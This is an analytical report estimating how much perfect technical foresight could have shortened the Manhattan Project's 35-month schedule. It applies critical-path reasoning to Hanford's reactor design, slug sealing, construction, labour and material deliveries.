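# How much perfect foresight could have shortened the Manhattan Project

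## The question and the schedule as it happened

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help, during the Second World War. The US Army created the organisation that ran it in August 1942. The first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, about 35 months later, and two more destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. How much shorter could those 35 months have been if the people in charge had known every technical answer on the first day?

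Perfect foresight would have made the Manhattan Project's research unnecessary, but workers would still have had to build the plants, so the time saved would have been limited. Much of the research still lay ahead in August 1942, when nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor and the world's stock of pure plutonium was a microscopic sample in Chicago. But the project was also one of the largest construction jobs of its time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the project's workforce at a little over 125,000 at its peak in June 1944, and finds that about two-thirds of all the years of labour went into construction.

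Forecasts from the time don't settle how much foresight could have shortened the project. Gosling (2010) reports two from late 1942 in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. The chemical company DuPont, which the Army wanted to build the plutonium plants, thought mass production of plutonium was possible by 1945 under the best circumstances, but unlikely. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt in December that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner. The first bomb test came about two weeks after that period ended. So the project finished close to the best date that informed people had thought possible, even though it began without most of the answers it needed. Perhaps the discoveries added little time because the plants determined the schedule. But Bush and DuPont presumably allowed some time for research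 in their forecasts, and the research may have used it up.

No single date separates the research from the construction. Gosling describes engineers settling plant designs based on unfinished research and skipping the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first, which led to shutdowns and repairs. Some of the time lost to ignorance was therefore spent on rework during the construction and operating months. Subtracting the laboratories' months from the total would miss that time. It would also subtract too much, since the laboratories and the building crews worked at the same time.

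### Two materials and two bombs

Fission is the splitting of an atom's core, which can happen when a neutron, an uncharged particle from another atom's core, strikes a uranium atom. It releases energy and more neutrons, about 2.5 on average for uranium-235 (Nagamiya 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). If enough of those neutrons split other atoms, the result is a chain reaction. Fissile material here means uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. In 1942 nobody had a useful amount of either. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in a bomb.

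One route to fissile material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7%. The two forms of uranium are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so an enrichment plant has to sort atoms by weight. According to Gosling, a single laboratory instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The project therefore built on a huge scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with an electromagnetic plant (code-named Y-12), a gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) and a smaller thermal diffusion plant (S-50).

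The other route makes plutonium from the common uranium-238 in a production reactor, which scientists of the time called a pile. At Hanford, in Washington State, operators loaded the reactors with slugs, short uranium cylinders sealed in aluminium, and left them there for a period called the irradiation time. After discharge, the slugs sat for a cooling period while their short-lived radioactive products decayed. Crews working by remote control in a separation plant then extracted the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements.

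The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium-235 into another so that together they could sustain the chain reaction. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, with explosives squeezing a plutonium core until it could sustain the reaction.

### The schedule and the money

Most of the dates below come from Gosling's chronology. The dates for the first processing of slugs and the assembly of the uranium bomb come from Sublette's *Chronology For The Origin Of Atomic Weapons* (1997). The Los Alamos laboratory, in New Mexico, designed the bombs.

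| Date | Event | Months from start (own calculation, to the nearest half) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District | 0 |
| 17 September 1942 | Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, takes command | 1 |
| 2 December 1942 | Physicists in Chicago achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction | 3.5 |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves the full-scale plants | 4.5 |
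| 16 January 1943 | Groves selects the Hanford site | 5 |
| 18 February 1943 | Construction of the electromagnetic plant begins | 6 |
| April 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos | 8 |
| 27 August 1943 | Crews break ground for the first Hanford reactor | 12.5 |
| 27 September 1943 | Construction of the gaseous diffusion plant begins | 13.5 |
| 4 November 1943 | The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge starts up | 14.5 |
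| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons a gun-type plutonium bomb | 23 |
| 27 September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts up | 25.5 |
| 26 December 1944 | Hanford begins processing irradiated slugs | 28.5 |
| 2 February 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first Hanford plutonium | 29.5 |
| 12 March 1945 | The gaseous diffusion plant begins production | 31 |
| 16 July 1945 | The first plutonium bomb explodes in the New Mexico test | 35 |
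| 31 July 1945 | Crews finish assembling the uranium bomb | 35.5 |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 36 |

More than nine months passed between the start of the first Hanford reactor and the test, over a quarter of the whole schedule (own calculation). The slow accumulation of plutonium may not explain all of that time. Los Alamos had given up on the plutonium gun only two months before the reactor started, and for much of the same period its staff were still learning how to make implosion work. The material and the design were both ready only at the end, so we can't tell from the dates alone which was holding up the other.

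Most of the project's money appears to have gone into construction. The project cost $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge took about $1.2 billion, Hanford $390 million and Los Alamos $74 million, or 4% of the total. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, divides the same total into "plant" and "operations" and finds that plant made up 73%. He takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off costs, which is plausible but a guess, because the underlying accounts don't define either term. Plant made up 87% of costs at Hanford but only half at Los Alamos. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

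That seems right as a description of where the effort went, but it does not follow that science took anything near 4% of the time. Ord separates "insight", the sudden progress that very able people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy, and points out that budgets understate insight. Scientists were cheap to employ but very hard to find. A cheap step can also hold up an expensive one for months, while other expensive work may cause no delay. The project spent $27 million on heavy-water plants, mostly as a precaution in case graphite failed as the material for slowing neutrons in the Hanford reactors. Foresight would have saved that money, but possibly no time.

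### Critical path and slack

The answer depends on which steps had to wait for others. Ord's chart of what a bomb required grades each item from easy to extreme but, as he notes, does not record sequence. Analyzing the sequence requires the critical-path method, which *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) set out for industrial projects. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) traces the method to a scheduling exercise that began at DuPont in December 1956, so DuPont had built Hanford without it.

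The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that fixes a project's earliest finish. Slack is the time by which a step can slip before it delays that finish. Take an invented project with three steps. Builders need 20 months to put up a factory, the factory then needs 6 months to make enough material, and meanwhile a separate laboratory needs 22 months to design the device that will use it. The project finishes when the slower branch does:

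finish = the larger of (20 + 6) and 22 = 26 months.

The factory and its production run take 26 months and the laboratory takes 22, so the factory branch is the critical path and the laboratory has 4 months of slack. Giving the laboratory its design on the first day therefore doesn't shorten the project. If the builders save 3 months, the project is 3 months shorter, but if they save 8, it is only 4 months shorter, because their branch then takes 18 months and the laboratory's 22 months become the critical path.

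Both effects matter for the Manhattan Project. Knowing an answer early would have saved time only if someone on the critical path was waiting for it, and a big enough saving on one branch would have moved the critical path to another. Adding up all the months of research, or all the delays in the histories, would therefore give the wrong total.

### What perfect foresight supplies

Perfect foresight means having in 1942 every correct answer in physics, chemistry and engineering that the project later found, without needing experiments to find them. It has to be complete, because partial foresight could mislead. Reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that rules out the gun-type design, and Los Alamos learned only in 1944 how serious the problem was. Ord suggests that if the project's leaders had foreseen it accurately at the start, they might have dropped plutonium altogether.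 With perfect foresight they would also have known that a plutonium bomb could work by implosion.

How much the answers are worth depends on what else may change, so it helps to work with three sets of rules.

Under *answers only*, engineers already know the answers, so they never have to wait for a result. The decisions, sites, labour supply and types of plant stay as they were. Roosevelt still approves the plants on 28 December 1942, and Groves still picks Hanford in January 1943.

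Under *answers and early commitment*, the government also trusts the answers at once, funds only what will work and skips tests done for reassurance. It drops the heavy-water precaution and the review committees of autumn 1942. The sites, the labour supply and the types of plant stay the same.

Under *answers and free choice of plant*, the planner may also choose any plant that the industry of 1942 could have built. The industry itself, its workers and materials, and the speed of physical processes such as radioactive decay stay fixed. These rules are the most speculative of the three, because the planner may need answers that the project never found. For instance, the project cancelled its work on the gas centrifuge, an enrichment machine, in November 1942. Small teams got it working after the war, and Ord judges that their improvements all used engineering techniques that already existed.

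The first two sets of rules differ because people who know an answer aren't always believed, as the years before the project show. In March 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD sent Washington a memorandum on how a uranium-235 bomb could work. According to Sublette, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, locked it up and showed it to no one. MAUD's main report reached Bush in draft that July, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants seventeen months later (own calculation). Disbelief doesn't account for all of that delay, since the United States was initially at peace and American scientists were still checking the British figures. Still, Ord counts the bare fact that a bomb was feasible among the programme's most important secrets, because governments hesitate to spend heavily on something that may not work.

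Even with a trusted answer, a contractor needs detailed drawings. The instruction to cool the reactor with water, for example, does not specify the length of every pipe. Sublette writes that DuPont's engineers released the drawings for the first Hanford reactor on 4 October 1943, ten months after the chain reaction in Chicago. Gosling writes that blueprints could not keep up with the construction crews at the electromagnetic plant. Perfect foresight should speed up drafting, since nobody has to redraw a part after an experiment goes badly. But under all three sets of rules, somebody still has to make the drawings, order the parts and wait for delivery.

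### Starting and stopping the clock

The schedule here starts on 13 August 1942, the date of the order that set up the Manhattan Engineer District. Other start dates are defensible. The National Park Service counts from 18 June 1942, and Ord counts from September, when Groves took over and the project got higher priority for scarce materials. Using either date would change the project's total length by two months at most.

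The end point used here is the first usable bomb, meaning an assembled device with enough fissile material and a working design, whether or not it has been tested. By that standard, the project finished on 16 July 1945 with the plutonium device in New Mexico. That device sat on a tower and could not be dropped from an aircraft, but its plutonium and design were good, and a planner with perfect foresight would have known that without a test. The uranium bomb was ready on 1 August. The bombing of Hiroshima would be a poor end point because Sublette records that a typhoon near Japan prevented an attack on 1 August, a delay that no knowledge of physics could have avoided.

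Counting from August 1942 leaves out about three years of basic research, much of it done on the initiative of small groups (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Their paper, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argues that a well-funded programme could have done that work much faster. Its best evidence is a memorandum on whether a bomb was feasible, which the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls apparently wrote in a few days in the spring of 1940. Ord puts American spending in the slow years at about $15 million, less than a hundredth of what followed. Insight was scarce in those years and there was little to build, so foresight would probably have saved more time then than at any later point.

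If Roosevelt had received the answers in 1939 and believed them, he might have had a bomb years sooner, even if the plants had taken just as long to build and run. Those years would have come from starting earlier rather than working faster. The 35-month clock therefore excludes them, but it also leaves out the period when answers were probably worth the most.

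## Plutonium: what had to be found out before building

DuPont's engineers released the drawings for the first Hanford reactor on 4 October 1943, nearly fourteen months after the clock started (own calculation). Construction crews could not begin the reactor itself without them. Part of the fourteen months went to finding answers that scientists did not yet have. For some of the rest, scientists had a good answer, but the people paying for the plant did not yet trust it. For the first four months, no company was under contract to design the plant.

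### The chain reaction and its materials

In August 1942 nobody knew for certain that a chain reaction would sustain itself in natural uranium. Enrico Fermi's team showed that it would on 2 December at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago's centre for plutonium research, with a stack of graphite and uranium called Chicago Pile-1. Planning for full-scale production had already begun. Groves had briefed DuPont on 31 October, and the government seems to have asked the company to take on full-scale production before the pile ran. The Laboratory's feasibility report, which already ranked the possible types of production reactor, is dated 26 November. DuPont signed its first contract for the plutonium plant on 21 December, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants a week later. The Chicago result surely helped with both decisions, but waiting for it can't have delayed the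 project by more than a few weeks.

The supply of uranium seems to have set the date of the experiment. A small pile loses too many neutrons through its surface, so the physicists could not test the idea on a laboratory bench. They needed about 45 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, and could not get that much of adequate quality until late 1942, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed on the memorandum in September 1943, just before DuPont's formal contract. It is probably pessimistic, because DuPont wanted the risks on record, but all three parties accepted its facts. Someone who already knew that the reaction would work could have skipped the experiment, but the refiners would still have had to produce far more uranium, since each Hanford reactor needed about 200 tons, along with 1,500 tons of graphite.

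The graphite and uranium both had to be extremely pure, because traces of some elements absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. Manhattan District (1946), the Army's official history of Hanford's design, says that manufacturers had essentially solved the graphite problem by the middle of 1942, before the scenario starts. Two companies were making graphite that absorbed about 20% fewer neutrons than ordinary commercial graphite. Uranium took longer. Hardly any was available for most of 1942, and it took until November to nearly solve the production problem. With the right refining methods in August, the manufacturers might have delivered a few months sooner. But the first Hanford reactor did not need its fuel until September 1944, so uranium purity had well over a year of slack on the actual schedule.

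DuPont also tested samples of graphite and uranium in a small test reactor at Hanford, which began running in March 1944. These tests would have been useful even with foresight, because someone who knew how pure graphite must be would still need to check whether a particular delivery was contaminated.

### Helium or water

The choice of coolant caused a longer delay, because so much of a reactor's design depends on it. Making plutonium releases a great deal of heat, and a reactor can make plutonium only as fast as its coolant can remove that heat. The Laboratory's November report ranked helium first, water second and molten bismuth third. This ranking was reasonable given what people knew, since water absorbs neutrons and corrodes metal, and helium does neither. DuPont accepted the helium design and worked on it through December and January.

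Helium cooling was hard to engineer. According to Manhattan District, the reactor would have needed a huge pressure-tight shell and large blowers that were hard to obtain quickly. Operators would have had to load and unload uranium under gas pressure, and radioactive impurities in the gas might have made the machinery impossible to maintain. The Laboratory suggested a water-cooled reactor in January 1943, and DuPont dropped helium in February with the Laboratory's agreement.

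In the answers-only scenario, DuPont would have designed for water cooling from the start. The change of plan came at most about two months after the contract, and the time lost was probably closer to one month, since DuPont only began assembling its staff for the work in January.

Manhattan District describes the Laboratory's January outline as already "extremely close to the final design". But the outline had the cooling water recirculating through cooling towers, because a single pass looked likely to use up a large part of a river and might contaminate it. Once Groves had picked a site on the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in the country, the engineers redesigned the cooling system to pump river water through once and return it. They also halved the planned power of each reactor to 250 megawatts, after lowering the water temperature to limit corrosion. The designers therefore had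 to wait partly for a site before they could settle the cooling system, since they could not have worked out from reactor physics which river they would have.

The designers also had to settle smaller questions, such as whether the tubes should be horizontal or vertical and whether the uranium should be in long rods or short slugs. They considered concrete for the shield that protects workers from radiation, then chose layers of steel and pressed wood. The Laboratory's outline had about 1,600 tubes running through the graphite, and DuPont raised the number to 2,004 as a margin against unknown fission products. The extra tubes later allowed the reactor to run despite xenon poisoning. The September 1943 memorandum still gives the number as about 1,500. Either that figure was old or the layout was changing within weeks of the drawings' release.

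As a precaution against unknowns, DuPont designed equipment to remove dissolved gases from the cooling water in every reactor area, and a purification plant in one area to make water nearly as pure as distilled. Neither turned out to be necessary. The engineers had left the purification plant out of the first reactor area to save time, so knowing that it was unnecessary would have saved labour and money but no time on the first reactor.

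### The chemical separation process

The chemists had even less to work with than the physicists. By September 1943, the total plutonium made for their experiments was about four-millionths of a pound, or just under two milligrams (own calculation). They had to develop a factory process on a microscopic scale, without the intense radioactivity that would be present in the factory.

DuPont's designers worked on four possible separation processes at once until early 1943, then concentrated on precipitation, in which an added chemical carries the plutonium out of solution as a solid. In June they favored bismuth phosphate over the one other remaining version of the process, mainly because the alternative posed worse corrosion problems. The same equipment and piping would have worked for either version, so the buildings did not depend on the decision.

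The uncertainty probably did not delay the first plutonium. Construction crews did little work on the separation plants until January 1944, because the reactors and fuel buildings came first and there was not enough skilled labour to build everything at once. The choice made in June 1943 therefore had about six months of slack (own calculation). In the answers-only scenario, DuPont would have had three fewer processes to design for, and its draughtsmen could have worked on the reactor instead. It would also have planned fewer separation plants; the original scheme had eight, and the final one had three.

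### The contractor, the site and the land

Several of the early waits had little to do with physics. Some of the waits in the table overlap, so the sum of their lengths isn't the total delay. The lengths and the judgements in the last two columns are this report's own.

| Wait | Dates | Main cause | Rules that remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a company to build the plant | 13 August to 31 October 1942 (11 weeks) | Organisation | Answers and early commitment, in part |
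| Reviews before DuPont signed | 31 October to 21 December 1942 (7 weeks) | Answers not yet trusted | Answers and early commitment, for the most part |
| Work on the helium design | December 1942 to February 1943 (up to 2 months) | Missing answer | Answers only |
| Finding a site | 14 December 1942 to 16 January 1943 (5 weeks) | Organisation | None, though it could start sooner |
| Authorising the purchase of land | 16 January to 8 February 1943 (3 weeks) | Organisation | None, though it could start sooner |

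The seven weeks before DuPont signed are the clearest case of distrust. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the company's staff spent three days in Chicago in November and reported grave difficulties but "no apparent fatal obstacles". The government asked DuPont to go ahead. DuPont, which had no experience of nuclear physics and repeatedly said so, replied that someone should first compare plutonium with the two other processes then under study. A committee of five, three of them DuPont employees, spent six days on the comparison. The company agreed only when the government asked again in December.

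Under answers only, knowing the answers makes no difference to DuPont's decision, because every decision keeps its historical date. Under answers and early commitment, there is no committee, and most of the reasons for reluctance are gone. DuPont could also have been approached before the date of its briefing. In August and September it had lent chemical engineers to Chicago for work that the Army would describe only as important. If Groves had gone to the company as soon as he took charge in late September, with answers that everyone believed, a contract by mid-October looks plausible, about ten weeks sooner than it happened (own estimate).

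The search for a site was already quick. On 14 December officials from the Army, DuPont and the Laboratory agreed on requirements that included an area of 12 by 16 miles for the plants, at least 25,000 gallons of water a minute, 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, and no sizeable town within 20 miles. They looked to the Pacific Northwest because of the demand for power. Three men inspected sites there and in California during the second half of December, and Groves approved Hanford on 16 January. The Secretary of War authorised the purchase on 8 February, a court granted possession on 23 February, and the Army acquired its first piece of land on 10 March. Having the technical answers sooner would not have sped up the legal work, but an October contract would have let the whole process begin about ten weeks earlier.

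The project's leaders first planned to put the reactors at Oak Ridge, but DuPont worried that an accident there could endanger Knoxville, 20 miles away. Choosing a remote site instead made it harder to find workers. A planner with perfect foresight would still have had reason to avoid Oak Ridge, knowing that a reactor that lost its cooling water could spread radioactive smoke over a wide area. Perfect foresight as defined here covers answers in science and engineering, but not the knowledge that the wartime reactors would never have a disastrous accident.

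### How long the drawings would have taken anyway

Helium had been ruled out as the coolant by February 1943, and the reactor drawings appeared on 4 October. Those roughly eight months are the largest block of time on the plutonium route before construction. They are also the hardest to divide into the time engineers spent settling questions that foresight would have answered and the time they spent drawing.

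The cost of designing Hanford gives a rough idea of how much work it took. Manhattan District puts it at about $2.7 million from February 1943 to March 1945, mostly pay for DuPont's design staff in Wilmington, Delaware. Assuming each member of staff cost $4,000 a year, the money would have paid for about 320 people throughout those 25 months. At $3,000 it would have paid for about 430, and at $5,000 about 260 (own calculations). The staff designed the whole works, including power, water and separation plants, so only some of them can have worked on the reactor's design.

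DuPont could not easily have added more staff, since it eventually put about 90% of its engineering staff and resources into the Manhattan Project. Secrecy slowed the people it had, because draughtsmen did not know what the plant was for and engineers learned what to do but not why. The Laboratory and the Army's representative also had to approve every final drawing that dealt with the process. Having the answers and committing early would shorten the approvals, though somebody would still need to catch ordinary mistakes.

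The wait delayed construction a little less than the release date suggests, because some work had already begun. Crews had broken ground on 27 August, starting with the water works, for which they needed to know only that the reactor would use water and how powerful it would be. Outside suppliers had started too. According to Manhattan District, the radiation shield took ten months from the start of planning to the start of assembly. Crews began assembling the reactor on 1 February 1944, so work on the shield must have begun around April 1943, six months before the release (own calculation). The Aluminum Company of America needed seven months to learn to make satisfactory tubes in quantity. Foresight would have saved most of that time, since the difficulty was in the method, but the company would still have had to make more than 6,000 tubes.

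For comparison, DuPont also built the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. It signed the contract on 8 January 1943 and the reactor started up on 4 November, so design and construction together took ten months, and the drawings must have taken less. But the pilot reactor had only 0.4% of the planned power of a Hanford reactor, and it was cooled by air, so it didn't need Hanford's elaborate water system.

On this evidence, it seems reasonable to allow four to six months for drawing the Hanford reactor with every answer known (own estimate). This assumes that a quarter to a half of the actual eight months was spent choosing between alternatives and redrawing, a share nobody has measured. Under answers only, with a start in mid-January 1943, the drawings would have been ready between mid-May and mid-July, about three to five months early. Under answers and early commitment, DuPont could have started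 around the beginning of November 1942 and finished between March and May 1943, about five to seven months early. Crews could have used the drawings that soon only if the site had enough labour and materials.

### Whether the pilot reactor held Hanford up

DuPont did not wait to learn from the pilot reactor before designing Hanford, although manufacturers normally would. Foresight therefore could not have saved the many months that waiting would have added. The pilot reactor started up a month after DuPont had released the Hanford drawings, and Manhattan District confirms that the engineers made the main design decisions before it ran. The pilot reactor was also air-cooled, so it could not have answered the hardest questions about water.

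The pilot reactor could still have delayed Hanford by drawing on the same engineers, because DuPont designed both at once, but the effect was probably small. If the pilot took a tenth of the design staff for all eight months, a share chosen only for illustration, moving those people to Hanford would have finished the drawings a little over three weeks earlier (own calculation).

The pilot did, however, make the first gram quantities of plutonium. It gave Los Alamos significant samples for detailed fission studies while the plutonium bomb was under design (Hayes, 2017, *Applications of Nuclear Physics*). Reactor-made plutonium also exposed the problem of plutonium-240. A project with perfect foresight would not need the pilot for these measurements, because it would already know the results.

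The pilot's role in training would have been harder to replace. Some of Hanford's operators learned their work at Oak Ridge or in Chicago. Without the pilot, they could have practised only on the Laboratory's research reactors near Chicago. Hayes says that the second of these was designed for 10 kilowatts. The third started up only in May 1944 and ran at about 300 kilowatts, less than 1/800 of the planned output of a Hanford reactor (own calculation). Written instructions are a poor substitute for experience running a reactor. A planner working under answers and early commitment might therefore keep the pilot for training, or accept a slower start at Hanford with more nervous operators. Crews could have practised the building work without a running reactor, as they did at Oak Ridge on a 16-tube model of a section of the Hanford reactor.

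DuPont told the government that it would normally expect more and longer steps between the laboratory and the factory, but Groves had already cut most of them. Perfect foresight would have saved much more time in a peacetime project, which would still have included those steps.

### Sealing the slugs

The drawings were finished almost a year before anyone knew how to jacket the uranium slugs. The aluminium jacket had to be completely tight, because water attacks uranium and a leak would let radioactive material into the cooling water. A burst jacket could also jam a tube and force the operators to shut the reactor down. The jacket had to fit closely enough to pass heat to the water, too. DuPont and the Metallurgical Laboratory both worked on the problem, and method after method failed. DuPont arranged for a supply of slugs with looser jackets in case nobody found a way to bond the jacket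 to the uranium.

Hanford began producing slugs in June 1944, but only a few percent passed inspection. In August, a small adjustment to the process raised the share to more than 75%. In September, workers stopped using the hydraulic presses and assembled the slugs by hand, which raised it above 90%. At a 5% pass rate, filling a reactor with about 70,000 slugs would have taken 1.4 million attempts, compared with about 78,000 at 90% (own calculations). Workers could strip a rejected slug and try again, so the uranium was not lost, but no workshop could have kept up with 1.4 million attempts.

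Operators put the first slug into the reactor on 13 September 1944, the day they took the building over from the construction crews. The sealing problem therefore does not seem to have delayed the start, but it was solved with almost no time to spare. If the reactor had been ready five months sooner, in April, it would have had no usable fuel. Knowing about water cooling and the right number of tubes would then have gained the project very little unless someone also knew how to seal the aluminium cans.

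Having only the answers would have removed almost all of this delay, because both improvements were changes of method that an engineer could have written down in 1942. The crews would still have needed some weeks of practice to become good at hand assembly, but they could have practiced at any time after the fuel workshops opened, while others were still building the reactor.

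## Plutonium: the construction work that remained

If DuPont had opened the Hanford site with every drawing finished and a reliable way to seal slugs, it would still have had an enormous amount to build. Construction used about 780,000 cubic yards of concrete and 40,000 railway carloads of material, according to Manhattan District. Work began in mid-March 1943 on land that was mostly sagebrush. Two years later the site had three reactors, three separation plants and a permanent town for more than 17,000 people. The first reactor received its first slug 18 months after the site opened (own calculation).

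### The order of work on B Reactor

The first of the three was B Reactor. Surveyors staked out its building six days after DuPont released the drawings.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 1943 | Crews break ground for the water works | |
| 10 October 1943 | Surveyors stake out the reactor building | 44 |
| 1 February 1944 | Crews begin assembling the reactor | 114 |
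| 19 May 1944 | Crews complete the cast-iron base | 108 |
| 11 June 1944 | Crews lay the last graphite block | 23 |
| 13 September 1944 | Operators load the first slug | 94 |

Crews laid the graphite core, the most unusual part of the reactor, in about three weeks, using blocks machined beforehand. That was 6% of the time between breaking ground and loading the first fuel slug (own calculation). Most of the remaining time went on excavation, concrete, steel and pipes.

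These stages had to follow one another. Crews poured the foundation in three parts, raised part of the shield walls, set the cast-iron base, and then laid the graphite. They added the top of the shield and the vertical control rods after that. DuPont had already taken one obvious chance to overlap work by putting a temporary cover over the reactor, so that crews could assemble it while others finished the building around it.

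### The separation plants

Crews broke ground at the western separation site in late June 1943 but had done only 3% of the work there by the end of the year. Skilled workers went to the reactors first. DuPont had also issued fewer than a fifth of the drawings for the separation plants by the end of September, so a full crew that autumn would soon have run out of work. Building much faster at this site would therefore have required both more workers and complete drawings.

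Progress was much faster in 1944. Crews finished the western site, which had two plants, that December, so nearly all the work there took 12 months. The eastern site, which had one plant, went from 6% complete at the end of April 1944 to finished in February 1945, nine or ten months later. At each site, crews did 15% to 20% of the total work in their best months. At that pace, either site would have taken five to seven months (own calculation), but nobody could have kept it up throughout because the pipework has to wait for the concrete.

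### Workers and beds

DuPont planned the camp expecting Hanford to need 25,000 to 28,000 construction workers, but the number peaked at 45,096 on 21 June 1944. Recruiters interviewed 262,040 people in 47 states and elsewhere and hired 94,307, more than two for every job at the peak (own calculation). They had to hire so many because workers kept leaving. Gosling describes a sea of tents and barracks where people had little to do and nowhere to go.

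Hanford was remote and the towns nearby had few spare rooms, so DuPont could hire only as many people as it could house. The housing shortage became serious in the autumn of 1943, and from late September to early December DuPont cut back work on the plants so that crews could build barracks. According to Popp and colleagues, some 5,300 workers were building the camp that November, about twice the peak in the original plan.

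The cutback began about when the reactor drawings came out. If the drawings had come out in June instead, they would have reached a site with even fewer beds for workers. In early 1944 the Army and DuPont turned to prefabricated huts, which needed much less labour on site. They could have done so a year earlier without knowing any more physics.

Pipefitters and electricians were especially scarce. The reactors needed miles of water pipe, and the separation plants moved radioactive liquids between stages through pipes that nobody could safely approach once the plant was running. The welds had to be right the first time, and the welding test eliminated 80% of applicants. By the summer of 1944 pipefitters were so scarce that the Army flew in four planeloads of them from the Southwest. It then released 198 soldiers who knew the trade, the first of whom arrived on 1 September. A deal with the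 electricians' union brought in 233 electricians and 89 linemen on 90-day loans from less urgent work.

DuPont could also get more work from the people it already had. In September 1943 it lengthened the standard week from 48 hours to 54, which in principle was equivalent to hiring an eighth more workers, but required no extra housing (own calculation). A campaign against absenteeism cut the rate from 9.8% in November 1943 to 5.3% in September 1944, equivalent to about another 5% (own calculation).

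### Steel, uranium and graphite

The separation plants needed about 700,000 feet of stainless steel pipe, as well as a special alloy that steel mills had previously rolled only in small amounts. Fabricators normally waited for drawings before ordering steel, so DuPont bought the steel for them several months before it released the designs. According to Manhattan District, this saved at least three to four months.

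Even so, late deliveries of pipes, equipment and a crane held up the main building at T plant, the first separation plant to operate, by about two weeks. In a smaller building next to the main one, where the plutonium solution was concentrated, a shortage of stainless steel tanks and pipes delayed installing equipment by about two months.

Uranium was less of a constraint on the first reactor. In September 1942 the Army bought about 1,200 tons of very rich Belgian Congo ore that was already stored in New York. Turning ore into pure metal was harder. The first loads for all three reactors took more than 20,000 billets, the thick metal bars from which workers made slugs, and the reactors then needed about 2,000 more each month. At 200 tons a reactor, those 2,000 billets come to roughly 60 tons of metal a month (own calculation). Refiners working at that rate could have supplied B Reactor's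 first load in a little over three months. To have the load ready by January 1944, eight months early, they would have needed to average only about 15 tons a month from the end of 1942 (own calculation). So metal probably wouldn't have held up an earlier reactor, although the refiners took time to reach their full rate.

Graphite doesn't seem to have caused a delay either. Late materials held up only one of the three reactor buildings, B Reactor, and the missing item there was handling equipment.

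### Which delays foresight would have removed

Most of the delays below come from Manhattan District. The last column is this report's own judgement.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | Would foresight remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated changes to the laboratories and fuel workshops during construction | Not recorded | Design changes | Yes |
| Slow machining of the first graphite | Not recorded | Untried method | Yes |
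| Late changes at one of the western separation plants | Not recorded | Design changes | Yes |
| Cutback in plant work to build barracks | About 10 weeks | Labour and housing | In part |
| Late handling equipment at B Reactor | 3 weeks | Deliveries | Perhaps in part |
| Late pipes, equipment and crane at T plant | 2 weeks | Deliveries | No, though orders could go out sooner |
| Late tanks and pipes at T plant's concentration building | 2 months | Deliveries | No, though orders could go out sooner |
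| Shortage of pipefitters at the second reactor | 2 months | Labour | No |

Nobody seems to have measured the time lost to design changes, which was spread over hundreds of small jobs, so adding up the lengths of the other delays does not show that labour and deliveries caused nearly all the lost time. The design changes also continued for a long time. According to Manhattan District, DuPont did not complete its final drawings until March 1945, after construction was over.

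Some of the labour and delivery problems also began as gaps in knowledge. The handling equipment at B Reactor may be an example. DuPont had a special cab built for the rear face of the reactor, where operators would deal with emergencies during unloading. Experiments and tests greatly delayed the cab's shipment, and DuPont finally sent it on a freight car adapted to run in a passenger train. If the cab was part of the equipment that arrived late, foresight would have recovered some of those three weeks.

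The housing shortage is a bigger example. DuPont had underestimated the number of workers partly because it did not yet know what it was building. Nichols (1944), a memorandum to Groves from the Army colonel in charge of the Manhattan District, attributes the rise in labour estimates by that January to the need to catch up on early hiring and to more nearly complete plans. With complete drawings in March 1943, planners could have counted the pipes and the yards of concrete, estimated the labour, and ordered enough barracks from the start. Crews would still have had to build those barracks, but they might not have had to stop work on the reactors.

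Foresight helps with deliveries in a similar way. It does not make a steel mill run faster, but it lets the customer order earlier.

### What extra workers could do

Adding workers shortens a job in proportion as long as everyone has something to do:

days = hours of labour ÷ (workers × hours each works per day).

A hundred people working eight hours a day would finish a hypothetical 96,000-hour job in 120 days, and two hundred would finish it in 60. If the space holds only a hundred at a time, the second hundred can work at night, and the job still takes 60 days. A third shift of a hundred cuts it to 40. Adding more people after that doesn't help, because the space is already full around the clock.

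At Hanford, extra workers sped up the building of roads, trenches, water works and barracks almost in proportion to their number, because that work was spread over a huge area. The reactor covered less ground than a tennis court. Crews had to fit a great mass of steel, iron and graphite into that space, in places to within a few thousandths of an inch, using about 1,200 different drawings. Manhattan District states that DuPont could not speed up this work simply by adding people, and could use more of them only by adding shifts.

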